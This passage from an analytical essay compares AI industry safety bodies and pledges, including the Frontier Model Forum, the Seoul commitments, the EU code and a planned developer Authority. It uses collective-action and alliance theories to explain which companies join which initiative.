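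Without such authority, the planned body would also have trouble enforcing its rules. Amodei conceded this in his November essay, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new organisation, without solving the problem.

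### Costly bodies and cheap pledges

If sponsoring costs more than signing, bodies should have few sponsors and pledges many signatories. The totals seem to agree at first.

| Initiative | Who organised it | Companies taking part | What they take on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | 4 developers | 6 by May 2024 | Funding and joint work |
| Seoul commitments | 2 governments | 16, later 20 | Publishing their own frameworks |
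| EU code | European Commission | More than 24, one in part | Detailed duties, heaviest for the most capable models |
| Alliance | Nvidia and partners | Over 120 by August 2026 | Sharing tools, with SAFE still a draft |
| Planned Authority | 3 developers | 3 | Undecided |
| White House Accord | US government | 6 | Internal controls and audits |
| Paris Call | French government | 10 | Disclosure, outside tests, shutdown mechanisms |

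There are few sponsors, as the models predict. Four developers founded the Forum, three planned the Authority, and five of more than 120 Alliance members led the drafting of SAFE. The volunteer's dilemma may explain why the three developers planned the Authority together. Each could have waited for another to write the rules, but sharing the work left less for each to do, and they knew who had to begin because the White House had demanded an industry consensus.

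The number of backers fits this pattern less well. The one-page Accord has six signatories, while the much longer EU code has more than 24. The code offers a legal convenience that the Accord doesn't, and many of its signatories are small companies whose models fall outside its most expensive chapter. Many of the Alliance's members, such as BlackRock, Visa and Capital One, use AI but don't train frontier models.

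It is fairer to compare the same 11 companies each time. Ten of them signed the Seoul commitments and eight signed at least part of the EU code. The Forum, the Alliance, the Accord and the Paris Call each attracted six. A body that charges for membership therefore attracted as many of these companies as two pledges that cost little to sign. The organiser's choice of guests may matter as much as the cost, because a company can't sign an accord at the White House without an invitation. The choice of companies also affects the result, since most of the 11 are on the list because they joined a body or signed a pledge.

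SAFE illustrates how the burden of joining can differ even when everyone faces the same rules. Suppose each report sets back the company that files it by 1 unit, in staff time and embarrassment, and benefits every other member by 0.1 units. If the other members file 20 reports a year, a bank that files none gains 2 units. A developer with ten incidents to report also gains 2 but loses 10, so it stays out, even though its reports would benefit each of 120 members by 1 unit, or 120 in all. The companies whose reports would help most may therefore have the least reason to join.

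This could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic stayed out, even if rivalry with Nvidia played no part. Both had serious incidents to report in July, but they disclosed them publicly, which suggests that embarrassment alone wasn't keeping them away. They may also have preferred to write their own reporting rules, which the Authority would let them do.

### Close rivals on the same side

Landscape theory predicts that close competitors will join opposing alliances. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to the same customers, but they planned the Authority together. In the theory's terms, either the penalty for allying with a close rival is small or something outweighs it.

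The three developers may have joined because their reputations are linked. After the July break-ins, the public had reason to distrust all the leading developers, much as it distrusted all chemical companies after Bhopal. Or they may have joined because they face similar costs. All three already run large safety teams and test their models before release, so a standard based on their current practice would cost each of them little and a newcomer more. Both explanations fit the same three members, so the membership list is not evidence for one over the other.

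The Alliance looks more like what Bar and Leiponen found in mobile standards, where firms tended to support partners with different technology. Nvidia makes chips, Cisco makes network equipment, CrowdStrike sells security and Red Hat sells open-source software. They can share incident reports without helping a direct competitor very much. A few Alliance members, including Mistral and Microsoft, do compete with one another in AI models.

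How companies release their models may distinguish the two groups better than how closely they compete. The three companies planning the Authority keep their best models closed, while the Alliance promotes open ones. Meta fits neither group, because it has released open models but wasn't in the Alliance in October, and its chief executive opposed the regulator that the three companies wanted. Google and OpenAI have also released some open models.

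A simple probability calculation is a poor guide to how unlikely the grouping is. Nine companies in the table are in either the Alliance or the Authority, and a random choice of three for the Authority would produce this group once in 84 tries on average. But the calculation starts from a group that everybody already knew, and one can nearly always find something that three companies have in common after they have joined forces. It also treats each company's choice as independent, although the three talked to each other for weeks.

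The seven initiatives are not independent, so they test a theory much less well than seven separate cases would. The same few companies appear repeatedly, four of the initiatives came within four months of one another, and the break-in at Hugging Face influenced several. A single change in government policy, such as a revived executive order, could have altered the membership of more than one. Governments also arranged four pledges, so those aren't evidence of what companies would have proposed on their own.

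When The Information reported the plan in September, the Authority's founders had not yet decided who could join. Whether it turns away a developer such as Mistral or Meta would help distinguish an exclusive club from ordinary free-riding.
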